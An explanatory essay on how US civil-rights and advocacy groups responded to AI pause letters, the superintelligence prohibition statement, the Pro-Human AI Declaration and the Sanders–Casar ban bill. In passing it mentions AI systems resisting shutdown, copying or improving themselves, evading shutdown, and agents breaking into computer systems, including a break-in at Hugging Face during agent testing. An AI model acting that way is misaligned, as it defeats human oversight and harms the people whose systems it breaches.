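Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to disclose synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

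These demands don't conflict with a pause, and a legislature could require both. Publishing all its training data wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a larger model, nor would a pause force it to publish that data. Gebru and colleagues never argued that a pause would do harm, but they thought regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and labour.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that some people didn't have the privilege of ignoring harms already under way. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, answered that citing a paper meant claiming its support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. He also laughed off the idea that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. Tegmark was right about citations, but a reader who saw the paper in the first footnote could easily have assumed its authors supported the pause.

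### A complaint to the trade regulator

On 30 March, the day before that reply, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a small research and advocacy group founded by the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions of GPT. In its complaint, the center called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had acknowledged when it released GPT-4 that the model could reinforce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups.

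The center's legal argument relied on the commission's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and did not depend on superintelligence. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The center argued that GPT-4 fell short of the commission's own guidance that AI should be transparent, explainable and fair. It wanted independent assessments before any further release and throughout each product's life, and a public system for reporting incidents.

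Rotenberg also signed the pause letter, so he evidently saw no conflict between it and the center's position. The letter's signers wanted companies to stop training but would have let them sell the models they already had. Under the center's proposed ban on releases, OpenAI could have gone on training and testing in private. That ban could have kept a biased model away from employers, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

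The Federal Trade Commission never ordered the halt that the Center for AI and Digital Policy requested in its March 2023 complaint. The Washington Post reported that July that the commission was investigating OpenAI over false statements about people and over data security, and OpenAI released a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November. Still, the complaint shows that a group could ask a regulator to halt frontier models on grounds of bias. It was filed the same week that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on "Stochastic Parrots", the best-known critique of language models, rejected the pause letter.

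### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute replaced the time limit with conditions. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers "will" do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement has collected at least 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

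The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* answers the complaint that a pause changes only the speed of AI development, because the signers accept that people may decide never to build the technology. The institute also listed the loss of civil liberties and dignity among the dangers, before extinction. The organisers criticised companies for proceeding without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

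Civil-rights advocates have reason to find the second condition, strong public buy-in, inadequate. If 80% of the public supported building superintelligence, and most of the opponents belonged to a minority that expected police to use it against them, the condition would probably be met. But anti-discrimination law exists partly because majorities can consent to things that harm minorities. The statement's one-sentence demand doesn't specify who would measure consent or include any safeguard for people outside the majority.

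Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was among the statement's first signatories, along with Hinton, Bengio and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. People signed as individuals, so the statement is poor evidence of any organisation's position.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Organisations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), participants wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. They published its 33 principles on 4 March.

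One of these would prohibit superintelligence until there is public support and scientific consensus that it "can" be done safely. In October the signers wanted consensus that it "will" be done safely. The change is small but could matter, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without trusting any company to use it. The drafters would also require off-switches and forbid designs that let AI systems copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

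Much of the rest resembles what the institute's critics have demanded. The drafters oppose AI monopolies and industry self-regulation. They want companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly and to have no "undue influence over rules that govern them". They criticise an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to Gebru and Torres's complaint about transhumanism. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues described the institute itself as aligned with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans".

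None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, bias or equal treatment. A woman rejected by a hiring model might still benefit from some of them. The data principle would let her see and correct what a system had inferred about her, and another would make it possible to find out why a system caused harm. Developers and employers would be liable for "defects", though the drafters don't specify whether a defect includes scoring equally qualified women lower than men. The principles would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts, but wouldn't require anyone to test hiring models for bias.

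By May 2026 the organisations that had endorsed it included Public Citizen, Common Cause, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Encode, and Tech Equity, which works on technology's effects on housing and jobs. The NAACP, the Leadership Conference, the Algorithmic Justice League, AI Now and DAIR were not on the list.

These groups may be absent for several reasons, including that nobody asked them. The Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 200 organisations, so it may take longer to agree on a position than a single union would. At least one of its members, the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed the declaration separately.

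The choice of allies may also have mattered. The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, is listed first among the organisations. Bannon, again an endorser, was chief strategist in a Trump White House whose policies the NAACP repeatedly opposed. People who think extinction is likely can treat such differences as secondary, but an organisation that regularly fights those policies has more to lose from appearing beside him. Neither the NAACP nor the Leadership Conference is known to have given this as a reason.

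Some endorsers had been on the critics' side. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now and now president of the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual. In 2023 she had argued in Fast Company that the biggest risk from AI was the corporations that control it, not machines becoming conscious. She may have signed for the principles on privacy and monopoly, so her signature doesn't show that she changed her mind. Mike Kubzansky, who heads Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, also signed.

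Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration while noting that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. AI Now could in theory have endorsed it while objecting to the premise about superintelligence, so disagreement on that one principle doesn't fully explain why it wasn't among the endorsers.

### Distrust the executives, believe the danger

In September 2026 the companies themselves began calling for a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Amodei called for one a few days after Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

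Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, responded on 14 September 2026 in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," Greer said, and she dismissed the executives' belief that they were best placed to write AI policy as "horseshit". But she said people should take the technology's danger seriously. She wanted Congress to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and to prevent future harm, with advice from independent experts and affected communities.

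Greer said unregulated AI was "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", whether people used AI to kill each other or swarms of AI agents did immense harm.

However, she did not endorse a pause. She asked for strict regulation that would not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. Some pauses would do both. For example, if the law forbade training anything above today's best model, Google and OpenAI could keep selling what they have, while a university group two generations behind might never be allowed to catch up. Exempting smaller developers would avoid part of this, but people who worry about catastrophe would then ask what happens when an exempt developer reaches the frontier.

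Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reached a similar view in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published in the Indian outlet Newslaundry. They divided opinion into people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think the executives are fooling everyone, and people who don't know, then proposed a fourth camp that believes both claims. Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to make a sensible one.

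AI Now has been more sceptical. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, was one of ten experts WIRED asked about AI's dangers in November. According to a summary in AI Now Institute's *Press* archive, she separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended the established methods of risk assessment. Under those methods, a nuclear operator has to identify what could go wrong and show that the plant is acceptably safe before starting it. A regulator who applied the same rule to frontier AI could hold up a model just because its developer had not shown that it was acceptably safe. Khlaaf's preferred methods could therefore lead to a halt even if nobody had proved that extinction was likely.

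In her October interview, Gebru treated the executives' warnings as marketing and regulatory capture. The Leadership Conference does not appear to have commented on the slowdown calls, though its silence is weak evidence of its view.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea of a prohibition into a bill, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main parts:

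- a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models
- supervision by that agency of frontier systems at every stage, including the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown
- up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get round the ban or pause, and the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, for companies
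- a foreign policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere

The bill's definition of superintelligence is far broader than the Future of Life Institute's. It covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment.

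A model could perform about as well as an average professional in law, accounting, medicine and programming, but no better than the best people in any of them. The bill would probably cover such a model, but the institute's description would exclude it because it doesn't outperform all humans. Current models may already be close to this level, at least in programming and mathematics, so a court might have to decide whether products already on sale are illegal.

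If they are, an employer that uses one to read job applications would have to stop. The bill would not affect the simpler hiring model from the earlier example, because that model performs only one task. The sponsors' summary of the agency's duties covers dangerous capabilities but not discrimination. Sanders's data center bill that March had made protecting civil rights one of the conditions for ending the halt, so Color Of Change had more reason to support that bill than this one.

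The clearest public support among the groups that organised the data center campaign comes from environmentalists. In *Congress*, a petition for the bill, Food & Water Watch tells supporters that top scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Its June letter had objected to data centers mainly for their current effects on communities. Food & Water Watch was evidently comfortable using both arguments, but its support can't be attributed to MediaJustice or the letter's other signatories.

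Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) called the proposal sweeping. According to Common Dreams, Casar and Sanders were still promoting it on 1 December, when Casar said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Like the data center bills, it will almost certainly lapse in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Where the groups stand

The table shows public positions on three of the proposals, alongside other halts that the groups or their leaders have sought. It omits the October 2025 statement, which people signed as individuals, and the superintelligence bill, on which none of these groups has a documented position. A dash means that a group's position is not established, not that it opposes the proposal.

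| Group | 2023 pause letter | Pro-Human AI Declaration, by May 2026 | September 2026 slowdown calls | Other halts sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Its founder, Gebru, rejected the letter's reasoning | Not listed | Gebru called the warnings marketing | – |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Its founder, Rotenberg, signed | Endorsed | – | New commercial releases of GPT |
| Public Citizen | – | Endorsed | – | – |
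| Common Cause | – | Endorsed | – | – |
| Encode | – | Endorsed | – | Risk scores as a replacement for cash bail |
| AI Now | – | Not listed | – | New data centers |
| Algorithmic Justice League | – | Not listed | – | Government face recognition |
| Fight for the Future | – | Not listed | Distrusts the executives but wants strict regulation | Face recognition |
| Leadership Conference | – | Not listed | No statement found | Domestic mass surveillance, according to the head of its technology center |
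| NAACP | – | Not listed | – | Data centers, until communities have information and oversight |
| Color Of Change | – | Not listed | – | New data centers |

Most of the groups that did not sign the declaration have sought a halt to a different technology. They disagree with the signers more about which technology to stop, and why, than about whether governments may stop one.

### Why some groups decline

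Distrust of sponsors explains much of the 2023 reaction. Gebru and colleagues singled out the Future of Life Institute's ideology and one of the world's richest men. Musk registered xAI that same month, which later gave other critics a reason to agree. But distrust does not always lead to refusal. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and Public Citizen endorsed a declaration that the institute helped to organise and promote, and Greer took the danger seriously while trusting almost nothing the executives said. Distrust is also a poor reason to stay away from the Sanders–Casar bill, because its sponsors are politicians who want to imprison violators.

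Disbelief in the risk is the explanation with the best direct evidence, because some of the critics have stated it. Gebru and colleagues called the digital minds "imaginary", Khlaaf's institute describes extinction claims as unsubstantiated, and Buolamwini doesn't believe in the danger from superintelligent agents either. On this view, a ban on superintelligence alone would do very little, because companies would give up a product they can't make and might get credit for restraint while continuing to sell biased products.

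This reason is weaker against the bill's pause, which would also stop systems that companies can build. A sceptic could support that pause to limit electricity use or corporate power, much as Color Of Change backs a moratorium whose text includes extinction warnings. The absent groups also may not all be sceptics. The NAACP has been busy with turbines and power bills, which is little evidence of what its leaders think of superintelligence.

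For the large civil-rights organisations, limited missions and small staffs are a more likely explanation for not signing. The Leadership Conference's technology center is small, and a wrong position on a complicated bill could damage its standing with legislators whose support it needs on bias testing. Mission matters more than staff time, since signing a ready-made declaration takes much less work than writing a bill. The NAACP had no tradition of working on computing regulation, but it took up data centers once their pollution and costs reached Black communities. It might do the same for frontier AI if AI agents began breaking into the computer systems of hospitals or benefits offices that its members rely on.

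Few groups have given doubts about enforcement as their reason, though such doubts would be reasonable. The 2023 letter relied first on companies' goodwill, and the companies ignored it. Campaigners who saw San Francisco police get around a face-recognition ban have reason to ask how an agency would detect secret training. If enforcement were the main obstacle, however, these groups should have preferred the Sanders–Casar bill to the voluntary proposals, but none of those absent from the declaration has publicly done so.

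If Sanders and Casar reintroduce the bill in the new Congress with a duty to test deployed systems for discrimination, the groups' responses would help distinguish between these explanations. A group that had stayed silent because the subject was outside its mission would have a reason to support the new bill. A group that still refused would more likely object to the bill's premise, its sponsors or its effect on open models, and could be asked which of these was its reason.
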